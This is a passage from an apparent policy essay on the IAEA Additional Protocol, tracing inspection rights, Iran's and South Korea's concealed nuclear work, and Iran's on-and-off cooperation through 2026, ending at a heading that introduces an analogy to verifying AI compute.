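| Declared workshops, research without nuclear material, and places that received listed imports | Resolving a question or inconsistency | Look around, take environmental samples, use radiation detectors, examine production and shipping records |
| Any other location the IAEA specifies | Resolving a question or inconsistency | Take environmental samples first, and look around only if the samples do not settle the matter |

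If the IAEA has a question about a place, it normally has to let the state explain before requesting access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit. To request access, it must give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons and planned activities. Inspectors already on a site for a routine inspection or to check design information can ask to see another building there at two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances. Under the protocol, inspectors at the Tehran reactor could have asked in the morning to see the laboratories next door that afternoon.

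The visit takes place during working hours unless the state agrees otherwise, and the state may send escorts as long as they do not delay the inspectors. The state also cannot delay a visit by leaving a visa application unprocessed. Inspectors are to receive multiple-entry visas, valid for at least a year, within a month, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a research group in Washington.

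With twenty-four hours' notice, a state could remove documents or a small test rig, but it could not empty an enrichment hall and probably could not remove every particle of uranium. Iran had months to renovate Kalaye Electric, and samples taken there still contained enriched uranium.

The last line of the table covers "[a]ny location specified by the Agency", as quoted in Kerr and Nikitin's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* (2017). But the IAEA needs a question or an inconsistency to start from, and its inspectors may at first do no more than take samples there, so the Protocol does not grant the right to inspect anywhere at any time that people sometimes describe. If the state is unable to provide access, it has to make every reasonable effort to satisfy the IAEA at adjacent locations or by other means. If the state refuses, the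 IAEA has the same recourse as it had without the Protocol. Kerr and Nikitin explain that the Director General can then call for a special inspection, which may need the Board's approval.

Article 7 allows a further restriction, known as managed access. A state can ask for arrangements that protect commercial secrets, keep sensitive weapons-related knowledge from spreading, or meet safety and security rules. The state might cover a machine with a sheet or choose the route inspectors walk. The IAEA weighs each proposal against what it needs to find out. The arrangements must not stop it from giving credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

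Military sites cause the most argument. Kerr and Nikitin conclude that both the Protocol and the comprehensive agreement permit access to military facilities for safeguards. Behrouz Kamalvandi, the spokesman for Iran's atomic energy organisation, told the Financial Tribune, an Iranian newspaper, that inspectors could not enter military sites because the Protocol does not mention them. But the Protocol gives inspectors a right to visit any location and makes no exception for military sites. Kamalvandi added that a state which fears for its national interests can offer access to the surrounding area instead. The Protocol does allow alternatives, but for a state that is "unable" to give access, which is a narrower condition than being unwilling.

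All of these visits require the IAEA to have a specific location to inspect. Article 9 also provides for wide-area environmental sampling, in which inspectors would collect air, water, soil or vegetation across a region to look for a plant whose location they don't know. The IAEA may not request this sampling until the Board has approved the technique and its procedures and the IAEA has consulted the state. The Board is not known to have given that approval. The technique is also better suited to finding reprocessing plants, which release krypton-85, a gas that travels far, than centrifuge plants, which leak so little uranium that a sampling network would have to be dense and expensive to detect one.

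### Iran's hidden activities under the Protocol

The next table treats the Protocol as if it had bound Iran at the time of each activity, although the Model Additional Protocol dates only from 1997. The articles in the last column correspond to places in the table above. Article 5.a.(i) covers buildings on a site, Article 5.b covers declared workshops and research, and Article 5.c covers any other location the IAEA specifies.

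| Hidden activity | What the Protocol would have made Iran declare | Article allowing a visit |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy water plant, Arak | Approved ten-year plans, 2.a.(x), and production once it began, 2.a.(iv) | 5.c, then 5.b once declared |
| Centrifuge parts, Kalaye Electric | Rotor tubes and centrifuge assembly, 2.a.(iv), and development work, 2.a.(i) | 5.b, or 5.c if undeclared |
| Enrichment plants under construction, Natanz | Approved ten-year plans, 2.a.(x), and any centrifuge assembly there, 2.a.(iv) | 5.c, or 5.b for declared assembly |
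| Uranium compounds imported in 1991 | The building that held them, 2.a.(iii) | 5.a.(i) |
| Conversion experiments, Tehran and Esfahan | The buildings, 2.a.(iii) | 5.a.(i) |
| Plutonium separation, Tehran | The building, 2.a.(iii), and the use of exempted uranium, 2.a.(vii) | 5.a.(i) |
| Centrifuge tests with uranium gas, Kalaye Electric | The workshop and its research, 2.a.(iv) and 2.a.(i) | 5.b, or 5.c if undeclared |
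| Laser enrichment, Tehran and Lashkar Ab'ad | Work without uranium, 2.a.(i), and assembly of laser systems, 2.a.(iv) | 5.a.(i) in Tehran, 5.b or 5.c at Lashkar Ab'ad |

The Protocol would have made the most difference at Kalaye Electric. Engineers there made and spun centrifuges without uranium for two years, and Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement did not require it to report that work. Under the Protocol, Iran would have had to include the 1997 work in the update due by 15 May 1998, and leaving it out would have been a breach.

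The Additional Protocol would have been of limited help at Natanz. The general ten-year plan it requires can mention enrichment without naming a town, and the Protocol does not require a state to submit the design of a plant under construction. The revised Code 3.1, which Iran accepted only in February 2003, addresses that gap more directly.

Iran already had a duty to report the uranium shipment, the conversion work, the plutonium and the enrichment tests, and ignored it. In these cases, the Additional Protocol would have given inspectors access. Several of the activities took place at sites they visited regularly, and they could have asked to see the buildings without first suspecting anything.

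The Protocol would also have saved time. Inspectors waited about six months to take samples at Kalaye Electric, and about as long for their first visit to Natanz. Under the Protocol, the IAEA could have asked to sample either site with a day's notice, as soon as it knew the location and had a question to resolve about it.

### What a cheating state has to keep consistent

Why would the Additional Protocol work against a state that is already violating its safeguards agreement? A government that had falsified its uranium accounts would probably have been willing to leave a workshop off its declaration under the Protocol as well.

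To keep Kalaye Electric secret under the Protocol, Iran would have had to leave the workshop out of its manufacturing declaration and the engineers' work out of its research declaration. In its ten-year plan, it would have had to omit the enrichment plant the parts were meant for, or claim that the machines came from somewhere else. Each May, it would have had to repeat the deception and keep it consistent with its officials' speeches and with whatever exporters had reported. It would also have needed an answer ready if inspectors asked to take samples.

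Invented numbers can illustrate the burden. If five false or missing entries each have an independent 10% chance of raising a question in a given year, the state has a 41% chance of facing at least one question that year (1 − 0.9⁵) and a 93% chance over five years. In practice the chances would be lower, because one good cover story protects all the entries and so they are not independent.

The easiest way to hide a workshop is to leave it out of the declaration, because the omission contradicts nothing else the state has declared. Cross-checking therefore works best where a secret programme involves something visible, such as a declared site, a foreign supplier who files reports, or scientists who also publish. A state that could mine its own uranium, make its own machines and keep a separate staff at a remote site would have few false statements to keep consistent. Iran in the 1990s, by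 contrast, depended on imported parts and uranium, and it used a declared research centre for its chemistry.

The wider declaration also changes what a leak can prove. If a defector had revealed Kalaye Electric at the end of 1998, Iran could have answered truthfully that it had no duty to declare the site. Under the Protocol, the same revelation would have proved a violation even if inspectors found no nuclear material.

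### South Korea's admission

South Korea has had a comprehensive safeguards agreement since 1975 and an Additional Protocol since 19 February 2004. Six months after the Protocol entered into force, the country admitted that scientists at a government institute had secretly enriched uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) describes the events before that admission.

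In December 2002 and again in April 2003, the IAEA asked to visit the institute's laser centre in Daejeon. It had no right to insist, and South Korea refused both times. In March 2004, with the Protocol in force, South Korea let inspectors in but would not let them take environmental samples until it had submitted its declaration. It still maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. On 23 August, in its first declaration, it informed the IAEA that scientists had used lasers to enrich uranium in early 2000. They had started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and produced about 200 milligrams of uranium enriched to an average of 10.2%, and in places to as much as 77%.

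The South Korean government said it had not known about the tests, and officials told The Independent that it learnt of them while drawing up its first declaration under the Protocol. If that is true, the Protocol's reporting requirement mattered as much as its inspections. To complete the declaration, the government had to ask its laboratories what they had been doing, and it knew that inspectors with the right to take samples would follow.

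South Korea's declaration was still incomplete. It left out some of the work on converting uranium compounds into metal, which inspectors discovered only during follow-up visits. South Korea then told them that it had produced about 154 kg of natural uranium metal in the 1980s. In October it described a chemical enrichment experiment from 1979–1981, but only after the IAEA found public information and asked.

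Inspectors found the first trace of the plutonium work without the Protocol, at a declared reactor. In November 1997, samples from hot cells at a research reactor in Seoul contained two particles of slightly irradiated uranium with plutonium, which matched nothing South Korea had declared. The IAEA treated the result with caution because the technique was new there. When it raised the matter in December 1999, South Korea admitted nothing. In March 2004, after further samples had confirmed the finding, South Korea acknowledged that scientists had dissolved irradiated uranium in 1982 to study plutonium separation. The explanation took more than six years to obtain and came six weeks after the Protocol entered into force, so the prospect of wider access may have helped here as well.

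In November 2004 the Board called South Korea's failure to report these activities a matter of "serious concern", according to the chairman's conclusion published by the IAEA (2004). It also noted that the quantities were not significant and that it had seen no sign of the experiments continuing. The Board welcomed South Korea's corrective actions and did not report the country to the Security Council.

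South Korea's case is good evidence that the Protocol can reveal work that part of a state has hidden from the rest, or that a government no longer thinks worth hiding, but much weaker evidence that it can reveal a secret programme run by the government itself. The IAEA reported that about fourteen scientists took part in the laser work, and South Korea said that only the institute's president had authorised it. Iran had run its centrifuge programme through its national atomic energy organisation since 1985, so its leadership would have learned nothing new from a form sent to its laboratories.

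### The broader conclusion

For a state with only a comprehensive safeguards agreement, the IAEA concludes each year at most that declared nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. If the state also has a Protocol in force, the IAEA can draw what it calls the broader conclusion, that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". It can do this only if it finds no sign that the state has diverted declared material and no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country.

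The IAEA does not draw the broader conclusion for a state without the Protocol, because finding no signs of a secret plant is weak evidence if inspectors had few chances to see any. As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that a state has a secret plant. If the IAEA would notice signs of such a plant only one time in ten, a year without signs reduces that chance to 9.1%. If it would notice them seven times in ten, the chance falls to 3.2%. A year without signs is therefore stronger evidence under the Protocol, though some doubt remains.

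A state does not get the conclusion automatically with the Protocol. For 2025, the IAEA drew it for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63 that had both treaties in force, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). States can also lose it. The EU regretted that Ukraine had again not received the conclusion, because conditions beyond its control kept inspectors from some of its declared material.

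States have a practical reason to want the Additional Protocol. Once the IAEA is satisfied that a country has no hidden reprocessing or enrichment plant, it can worry less about low-risk material at declared plants and plan its inspections accordingly, an arrangement it calls integrated safeguards. Gulf News' *What does the IAEA's latest nuclear assurance mean for the UAE?* reports that the United Arab Emirates qualifies for integrated safeguards after receiving the broader conclusion four years in a row.

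### States that decline

According to the IAEA, 182 states had comprehensive safeguards agreements at the end of 2024. Of these, 137 also had an Additional Protocol and 45 did not. The IAEA counted 144 states with a Protocol in force on 30 June 2025, including 138 with comprehensive agreements. The European Union records that Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026, which would bring the total to 146.

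Some of these states have little nuclear material and few officials to handle the paperwork. They object mainly to the effort involved, and the IAEA has written simplified guidelines to reduce it. Others refuse on principle. Brazil said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would not accept any additions to the NPT's restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on their own disarmament. Egypt has long declined further commitments while Israel stays outside the NPT.

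These objections are about the bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Brazil's has some merit, since the Protocol places more obligations on states without nuclear weapons and does nothing to speed up disarmament. But whatever a state's reason for refusing the Protocol, the IAEA has the same difficulty judging whether its declaration is complete.

Brazil has also wanted to protect its centrifuge technology, and in 2004 it argued with the IAEA over how much of the machines inspectors could see. The Protocol allows managed access in such cases, but a government has to trust the IAEA to accept its arrangements and keep its secrets. Brazil can also cite the joint agency through which it and Argentina inspect each other's plants, but that agency mainly checks declared material, so it is no substitute for the Protocol in detecting undeclared sites.

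States that decline the Additional Protocol also insist that it is voluntary, and legally they are right. Most states have accepted it, and the European Union calls the Protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement together "the current verification standard under the NPT", but the Protocol does not bind states that have not accepted it.

Iran has applied its Additional Protocol provisionally, without bringing it into force. Article 17 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s) Between State(s)* (1998) lets a state declare that it will do this at any date before its Protocol enters into force. The Director General then informs all member states. The article sets no minimum period for provisional application and no procedure for ending it.

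## Iran with and without the Additional Protocol since 2003

Iran never ratified its Additional Protocol, so its government could accept or drop the extra obligations by letter. It did each twice, which divides the years since 2003 into four periods.

| Period | What Iran declared | Where inspectors went | What they learned | What the IAEA could not conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2003 to February 2006, with the Protocol | Nuclear material, mines, fuel-cycle research, centrifuge workshops | Declared plants, mines and workshops, and defence-related sites by special permission | Much of the history of Iran's enrichment and plutonium work | That Iran had nothing undeclared |
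| February 2006 to January 2016, without it | Nuclear material and the plants that held it | Declared plants, and some centrifuge workshops from 2014 | How much uranium Iran enriched at declared plants, and how far | The same |
| January 2016 to February 2021, with it | As in the first period, with more detail under the 2015 nuclear deal | Declared plants and workshops, and three undeclared locations | That all three locations held traces of uranium | The same |
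| Since February 2021, without it | Nuclear material until June 2025, very little since | Declared plants until June 2025, then mainly Bushehr | The size of Iran's uranium stock up to June 2025 | Since June 2025, even that Iran had diverted no declared material |

### The agreement of October 2003

Iran first committed to the Protocol on 21 October 2003, when the foreign ministers of Britain, France and Germany came to Tehran. It agreed to sign the Protocol and begin ratifying it, to cooperate with the IAEA under the Protocol's terms in the meantime, and to suspend enrichment and reprocessing voluntarily. Hassan Rowhani, who led the talks as secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said Iran's right to peaceful nuclear energy had been emphasized, according to the state news agency IRNA (2003). The ministers said Iran could expect easier access to modern technology once it had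 resolved their concerns. Neither side set a date for carrying out its part.

Iran's ambassador signed the Protocol in Vienna on 18 December. According to the IAEA's *Iran Signs Additional Protocol on Nuclear Safeguards*, Iran stated that it was already acting in accordance with the Protocol's terms, pending their entry into force. Later IAEA reports describe Iran as acting "as if" the Protocol were in force. Iran sent the declarations that the Protocol requires and admitted inspectors to the places it covers. It did so based on a letter it had written to the IAEA in November, and its parliament had not approved the Protocol.

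Inspectors made complementary visits to the Esfahan nuclear centre and to Karaj between 8 and 16 December 2003, before Iran signed the Additional Protocol (IAEA, 2004). Iran later said it had granted twelve such visits before submitting its declarations, although in its view the Protocol allowed them only afterwards. *Iran pleased with IAEA report* gives this count and Iran's figure of more than 670 person-days of inspection since February 2003. Iran was more accommodating about access before declarations than South Korea, which refused sampling until it had made its declaration.

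### The declarations of 2004 and the visits that followed

Iran submitted its first declarations on 21 May 2004, about three and a half weeks before the 180-day deadline. UN Secretary-General Annan (2006) forwarded the IAEA's reports from these years to the Security Council in *Letter dated 6 February 2006 from the Secretary-General*. The reports show what inspectors did with the declarations.

| Date | Place | Result |
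|---|---|---|
| 17 July 2004 | Gchine uranium mine and mill | Inspectors confirmed what Iran had declared |
| 6–7 October 2004 | Saghand mine and Ardakan mill | The same |
| 15 December 2004 | Uranium conversion plant, Esfahan | Inspectors found digging that Iran had reported late |
| 8 February 2005 | Gchine again | Inspectors asked for the construction contract |
| March 2005 | Heavy water plant, Arak | Iran was preparing to start the plant |

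These are only some of the visits. The IAEA mentions three between early September and mid-November 2005, so inspectors were using their new right a little more than once a month. Iran generally let them in on time and allowed sampling. It was slower to grant visas, and by August 2005 it had agreed to give multiple-entry visas to only fifteen inspectors.

The clearest gain from the Additional Protocol was information about Iran's uranium mines, which Iran did not have to report under its safeguards agreement. Gchine was designed to produce 21 tonnes of uranium a year, just over two significant quantities, and Saghand 50 tonnes. Without those figures, the IAEA would have had little basis for judging whether Iran had a source of uranium outside the safeguards accounts.

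The visits also raised questions that the IAEA would not otherwise have known to ask. A newly founded company with little experience of ore processing had designed, bought, built and tested the grinding line at Gchine in about a year. Iran had done no work at the site from 1993 to 2000 and had worked instead on Saghand, where the ore was much less promising. When inspectors asked for the drawings, they received some with the names, dates and project numbers blacked out. Iran said this was to protect a commercial secret. The IAEA found no sign of undeclared mining, but it could not establish who had really run the project.

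At Esfahan, the Protocol complemented the revised Code 3.1, which requires Iran to report a new nuclear building as soon as it decides to build it. Iran began work on a storage tunnel beside the conversion plant in September 2004, but the IAEA did not receive its letter with the design information until 13 December. The code made this delay a breach. Inspectors visited on 15 December and saw the excavation. It is unclear from this whether Iran would have sent the letter if no visit had been coming.

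Inspectors also visited centrifuge workshops, chosen at random from those Iran had declared, and sealed components and raw materials. They could apply the seals because Iran had suspended enrichment. The Protocol requires a state to declare how many rotor tubes it makes, but not to let the IAEA seal them. Some of what inspectors gained in these years therefore came from the deal with the three European governments and would have ended with it, even if Iran had ratified the Protocol.

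### Lavizan-Shian and Parchin

In June 2004, Board members raised Lavizan-Shian, a Tehran site that Iran had recently razed. Iran said that a Physics Research Centre, set up there in 1989, had given scientific advice to the Ministry of Defence. The IAEA asked for access on 22 June and visited on 28 June (IAEA, 2004).

By then there was very little to inspect. Iran said that the city of Tehran had reclaimed the land after a dispute with the ministry and had cleared it over two or three months from December 2003. The IAEA found the documents consistent with this account. Its soil and plant samples contained no nuclear material, but it warned that the clearance would have made traces hard to find. The clearance began in the same month that Iran signed the Protocol. Even if the timing was a coincidence, the right of access was of little use once the site had been razed.

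The IAEA identified four areas of interest at Parchin, a military complex south-east of Tehran where Iran makes and tests explosives. In January 2005, after months of discussion, Iran let inspectors choose one area and asked them to limit the number of buildings they visited. They chose five buildings, moved freely in and around them, and found neither nuclear material nor relevant equipment. When they asked to see another area, Iran replied in February that there was "no justification for any additional visit". It allowed the visit in November, and inspectors saw nothing unusual in the buildings they entered.

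If Iran had hidden something in one of the four areas and the IAEA had not known which, the January visit would have had a one-in-four chance of reaching the right area. In 2011 the IAEA reported information that Iran had installed a large chamber for explosives tests at Parchin in 2000, in a part of the complex that inspectors had not visited in 2005. Inspectors had found nothing on their two visits, but they had learned very little about the rest of the complex.

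The IAEA reported these visits as "transparency" measures, which Iran granted beyond what its agreement and the Protocol required. It reported a visit to Kolahdouz, a third defence-related site, in the same way, and found no nuclear activity there. The Protocol covers military sites only if the IAEA has a question or inconsistency to resolve. At Parchin, its evidence mostly concerned equipment with both civilian and military uses, so negotiating a visit was probably easier than defending a demand for one.

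### Questions the Protocol did not reach

By 2005 the IAEA was mainly trying to reconstruct the history of Iran's centrifuge programme, and the Protocol was poorly suited to this. It gives inspectors access to places and some records, but no right to interview anyone.

In 2003 inspectors found high-enriched uranium on Iranian equipment. They took about 300 environmental samples in Iran, but samples alone could not show whether Iran had enriched the uranium or, as it claimed, had bought contaminated parts. In May 2005 another member state, widely reported to be Pakistan, sent the IAEA some old centrifuge components. By August, laboratory results from those components supported Iran's explanation for most of the high-enriched uranium. The IAEA could not have obtained this evidence through any inspection right in Iran, because the components were in another country.

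Other questions depended on documents that Iran chose to show or withhold. Iran had said that its officials first met the centrifuge suppliers in October 1994, but shipping papers it provided in January 2005 showed that components had begun to arrive in January 1994. Iran then checked an official's passport and reported two earlier trips, in August and December 1993. It said it had no written record of the suppliers' original offer.

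The suppliers had also sold Iran drawings of a more advanced centrifuge, the P-2. Iran left these out of its supposedly full disclosure of October 2003 and acknowledged them in January 2004, after inspectors asked. It then claimed to have done nothing with the drawings from about 1995 until 2002. The IAEA doubted this, partly because an Iranian contractor who said he first saw them in early 2002 had modified the design within a short time. In 2004 the Protocol required Iran to declare its current and planned work, and Iran did list future P-2 research, but the Protocol did not require it to prove that it had left the drawings unused in earlier years.

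Late in 2005, Iran showed inspectors a 15-page document describing how to cast uranium metal into hemispheres, a shape used in nuclear weapons. The document came from the same suppliers, and Iran said they had included it on their own initiative. Iran let the IAEA read the document and put it under seal, but refused to hand over a copy. Iran also refused an interview with the former head of the Physics Research Centre, whom inspectors wanted to ask about purchases of equipment suitable for enrichment.

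ElBaradei wrote in September 2005 that "absent some nexus to nuclear material", the IAEA had limited authority to investigate possible weapons work. He therefore asked Iran for interviews, procurement papers and visits to military workshops. These requests went beyond the Protocol, but the Board later endorsed them. They were suited to checking a government's account of past concealment. A state with no such past might never receive them, so they are weaker evidence that the Protocol is inadequate for monitoring current work.

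In the same report, one of those Annan forwarded, ElBaradei wrote that "all the declared nuclear material in Iran has been accounted for", but that the IAEA could not yet conclude that Iran had "no undeclared nuclear materials or activities". The IAEA would repeat this assessment in various forms for years. ElBaradei added that reaching the latter conclusion takes a long time in any state, even after a Protocol has entered into force, and would take longer in Iran because of its past concealment. Iran had by then applied the Protocol for about twenty months.

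### February 2006

Iran ended its suspension of enrichment before it stopped applying the Protocol. It restarted uranium conversion in August 2005 and broke the IAEA's seals at Natanz and two centrifuge workshops on 10 and 11 January 2006, with inspectors watching. At the end of January, the IAEA's head of safeguards reported that Iran was still applying the Protocol. He also reported that, without the seals, his staff could effectively supervise centrifuge research only at the Natanz pilot plant.

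The Board met from 2 to 4 February in response to the resumption of enrichment research, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2006). It voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad ordered an end to voluntary cooperation the same day. The Los Angeles Times (2006) obtained a letter in which Iran demanded that the IAEA remove all surveillance beyond normal safeguards by mid-February. Iran cited a law, passed by parliament in November, that required the government to do this. The IAEA dates the end of its work under the Protocol to 6 February.

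Iran argued that it had applied the Protocol voluntarily, to build confidence, and was free to stop. This argument has considerable merit. Joining the Protocol is voluntary, Iran had not ratified it, and Article 17 sets no minimum period. The Board had asked Iran to "continue to act in accordance with" the Protocol until ratification, which sounds more like a request than a reminder of a duty.

One legal objection to how Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol has some merit. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state normally ends provisional application of a treaty by giving notice that it does not intend to become a party. Iran gave no such notice. It had promised the three ministers that it would ratify the protocol, and it did not withdraw its signature. But Iran has not ratified the Vienna Convention, and the objection holds only if Iran's letter of November 2003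 amounted to provisional application in the legal sense. Even if it did, Iran could satisfy the rule by sending a second letter that gives the required notice.

The timing is the more serious problem for verification, because Iran dropped the Protocol in response to a finding against it. Inspectors therefore lost their wider access just when the Board had decided that their questions were urgent. If Iran had ratified the Protocol, it could still have refused access, but doing so would have breached a treaty.

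From February 2006 the IAEA no longer had:

- yearly declarations about Iran's fuel-cycle research, centrifuge manufacture and mines;
- access to workshops that made centrifuge parts, and so a way to estimate how many machines Iran could install;
- the ability to ask at short notice to see other buildings on a nuclear site;
- access to mines and to the Arak heavy water plant;
- a basis for sampling at undeclared places without a special inspection or Iran's permission.

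### Ten years of counting declared uranium

Inspectors continued to visit Natanz and Iran's other declared plants, and they did this work well. In November 2014, for example, the IAEA (2014) put Iran's remaining stock of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 5% or less at 8,290.3 kg. For most of the decade, the agency had no comparable figure for centrifuges, because it could count those in declared halls but not those that Iran had made and stored elsewhere.

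The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007) warned that the agency knew less and less about Iran's current programme, because Iran no longer provided the information it used to. Inspectors also did not find the enrichment plant at Fordow, which Iran acknowledged in 2009 shortly before Western leaders announced it.

The Security Council tried to restore the missing access. In Resolution 1929 of 2010, as the IAEA (2012) summarises it, the Council *decided* that Iran must comply fully with its safeguards agreement and the revised Code 3.1, but only *called upon* Iran to act in accordance with the Protocol. In the Council's usage, "decides" normally creates a legal duty, while "calls upon" usually does not. Iran rejected the resolutions altogether. In a note published by IRNA (2014), it called them illegal and said it had suspended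 the revised code because of them. It also said it had applied the code voluntarily.

The IAEA continued to verify that Iran had not diverted declared material, but could not provide "credible assurance about the absence of undeclared nuclear material and activities in Iran". This wording hardly differs from 2005, so the Protocol's effect is hard to see in the IAEA's conclusions. The effect is clearer in inspectors' access to the centrifuge workshops, which they did not see again until after an interim deal in November 2013. Iran granted this managed access under the deal and did not return to the Protocol.

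### The second application, 2016–2021

On 16 January 2016 Iran began to apply the Protocol again under the nuclear deal it had reached the previous July with China, France, Germany, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. The deal limited enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. It also went beyond the Protocol by letting inspectors monitor Iran's production of centrifuge rotors for 20 years and its uranium concentrate for 25. Iran was to seek ratification of the Protocol by October 2023.

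ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, said his inspectors spent 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran. They made some thirty complementary access visits in 2019, more than twice the pace of late 2005. For the first four years, the IAEA reported that it had access to every place it needed to visit. It still did not draw the broader conclusion, and said it was continuing to evaluate whether Iran had undeclared material.

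In early 2018 Israeli agents seized an archive of Iranian nuclear documents in Tehran. That September, Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu publicly identified a warehouse at Turquzabad, on the edge of the city, as a store for nuclear equipment and material. Inspectors visited in February 2019, after satellite images had shown Iran clearing the site. Their samples contained particles of processed natural uranium.

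In 2019 the IAEA asked Iran about three other locations where it suspected undeclared material or activities around 2003. In January 2020 it requested access to two of them, Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused, saying that it would not answer allegations about the past, that the requests rested on fabricated intelligence, and that the Board had closed the subject in 2015. In June the Board called on Iran to comply. Iran and the new Director General, Rafael Grossi, reached an agreement in August, and inspectors visited both places by the end of September. They found uranium particles at each. The Protocol should have given inspectors access within days, but they waited about seven months for the first visit.

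The third location was Lavizan-Shian, the razed site that inspectors had visited in 2004 without finding anything. The IAEA came to believe that Iranian scientists had drilled into a disc of uranium metal there in 2003. It did not ask to go back, because it saw no value in revisiting cleared ground.

This record is evidence against the Protocol as a means of discovering undeclared sites. Documents and intelligence revealed all the locations. As far as is publicly known, inspectors found none of them by comparing Iran's declarations with one another. Inspectors also could not use the Protocol to enter Varamin or Marivan while Iran was unwilling to admit them.

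The Protocol did give the IAEA a way to act on a tip. Grossi could cite a specific duty that Iran was failing to meet, instead of asking for voluntary access or demanding a special inspection. The visits were still useful some seventeen years after the suspected work, because uranium particles remained at the sites. The suspected activities dated from before Iran had ever applied the Protocol, so the locations are little evidence of whether it could have hidden a new plant between 2016 and 2021. Nobody has shown that Iran ran an undeclared enrichment plant in those five years, but the Protocol can't be the only explanation, because the deal also gave Iran good reasons not to run one.

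Iran's claim that the matter was closed is weaker than its objection to the source of the information. The Board's 2015 decision concerned earlier questions about weapons research. According to the IAEA report that Tabnak published, Grossi told Iran in October 2026 that the Board's recent findings concerned possible undeclared nuclear material that the agency had identified since 2020. A state's safeguards agreement requires it to report such material, no matter who draws attention to it.

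Iran's second period of applying the Protocol ended much as the first had. The United States left the nuclear deal in May 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the enrichment limits a year later. In December 2020, days after the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh was assassinated, Iran's parliament passed a law that required the government to stop applying the Protocol unless sanctions relief came within two months. Iran stopped applying it on 23 February 2021. It could argue, with some justification, that it was withdrawing a concession because it had not received the agreed sanctions relief.

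For a while Iran kept cameras running in the centrifuge workshops and held on to the recordings. It removed the cameras in June 2022, and the IAEA has since said it cannot restore a continuous record of how many centrifuges Iran made.

### Non-compliance and the strikes of June 2025

Inspectors could still measure the uranium at declared plants. By mid-June 2025 Iran had roughly 440 kg enriched to 60%, which contains about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities.

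On 12 June the Board found Iran in non-compliance with its safeguards agreement because it had repeatedly failed since 2019 to cooperate fully over undeclared material and activities at several undeclared locations. The IAEA had asked about these locations under the Protocol, which Iran stopped applying more than four years before the finding.

The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan (spelled "Esfahan" in older IAEA reports). Inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that morning, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026), and they have never seen the plant. Diplomats believe it is in a tunnel complex at the Isfahan site, where inspectors came across the first tunnelling in 2004. The IAEA says it does not know the plant's exact location or "whether it contains nuclear material".

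Iran has told the IAEA that the plant exists, so it is no longer undeclared in the ordinary sense. But inspectors cannot compare the building with its drawings without knowing its location.

The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month for their safety. On 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. In Cairo in September 2025, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures for new inspections, but Iran declared that agreement terminated on 20 November, the day the Board adopted another resolution on Iran. The United States and Israel attacked again in February 2026.

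In June 2026, the American and Iranian presidents signed a memorandum that called for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium under IAEA supervision as part of a final deal. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported that Grossi expected inspections to go ahead. But President Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and inspectors did not get in.

On 9 September 2026 the IAEA Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time since 2006. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. Russia and China voted against and can veto any Council action, so this report is unlikely to lead to sanctions as the 2006 one did.

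By then the IAEA could also no longer verify that Iran had not diverted declared material, which it had been able to do through every earlier change in Iran's cooperation. The Board stated in its resolution of 10 June 2026 that the IAEA could not verify that Iran had diverted no safeguarded material to weapons, and the agency confirmed in its report of 13 November that it still could not rule out diversion of declared material. As Tabnak notes, that does not prove that Iran has diverted any. Grossi told reporters a few days later that the IAEA could not say where the 440 kg was or what had happened to it, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color.

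### Iran's reasons for refusing access

In February 2026 Iran told the IAEA that the attacks and continuing threats had made normal safeguards legally unworkable and practically impossible. Its ambassador, Reza Najafi, told the Board in September that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible". On 3 November Iran added that the American president was still openly threatening its nuclear facilities. President Masoud Pezeshkian has said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

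Bombed sites are dangerous for inspectors, and the IAEA has acknowledged that the attacks created an unprecedented situation. Iran also has a military reason not to report where its uranium survived, since the report could help someone target it. But any government that feared attack could use the same reason to withhold its whole inventory, and the fear would be most plausible in the states whose material worried others most. Grossi has offered to take Iran's safety and security concerns into account and to proceed gradually.

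Iran's latest condition for inspections is political. On 29 November 2026, Mohammad Eslami, head of its atomic energy organisation, said the IAEA could not demand inspections of sites under attack while refusing to condemn the strikes. *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (The Times of Israel, 2026) reports that he also said Iran had built underground because of threats from the United States and Israel. Grossi has told the Board that armed attacks on peaceful nuclear facilities violate the UN Charter and international law, but Iran wants him to name the two countries as responsible. The safeguards agreement does not make access depend on such a statement. Ten days before Eslami spoke, the United States, Britain, France and Germany had accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026).

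Iran's 1974 agreement with the IAEA requires it to report its uranium and give inspectors access to it, with or without the Protocol. But the Protocol would matter again as soon as inspectors returned. They would have to account for 440 kg of uranium that Iran may have moved and that bombs may have buried or scattered. If a tenth of it remained untraced, that 44 kg would be slightly more than one significant quantity. Inspectors would have to look beyond the declared plants to find out whether it was under rubble or in a building unknown to them.

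## Why checking declared AI compute leaves the same gap

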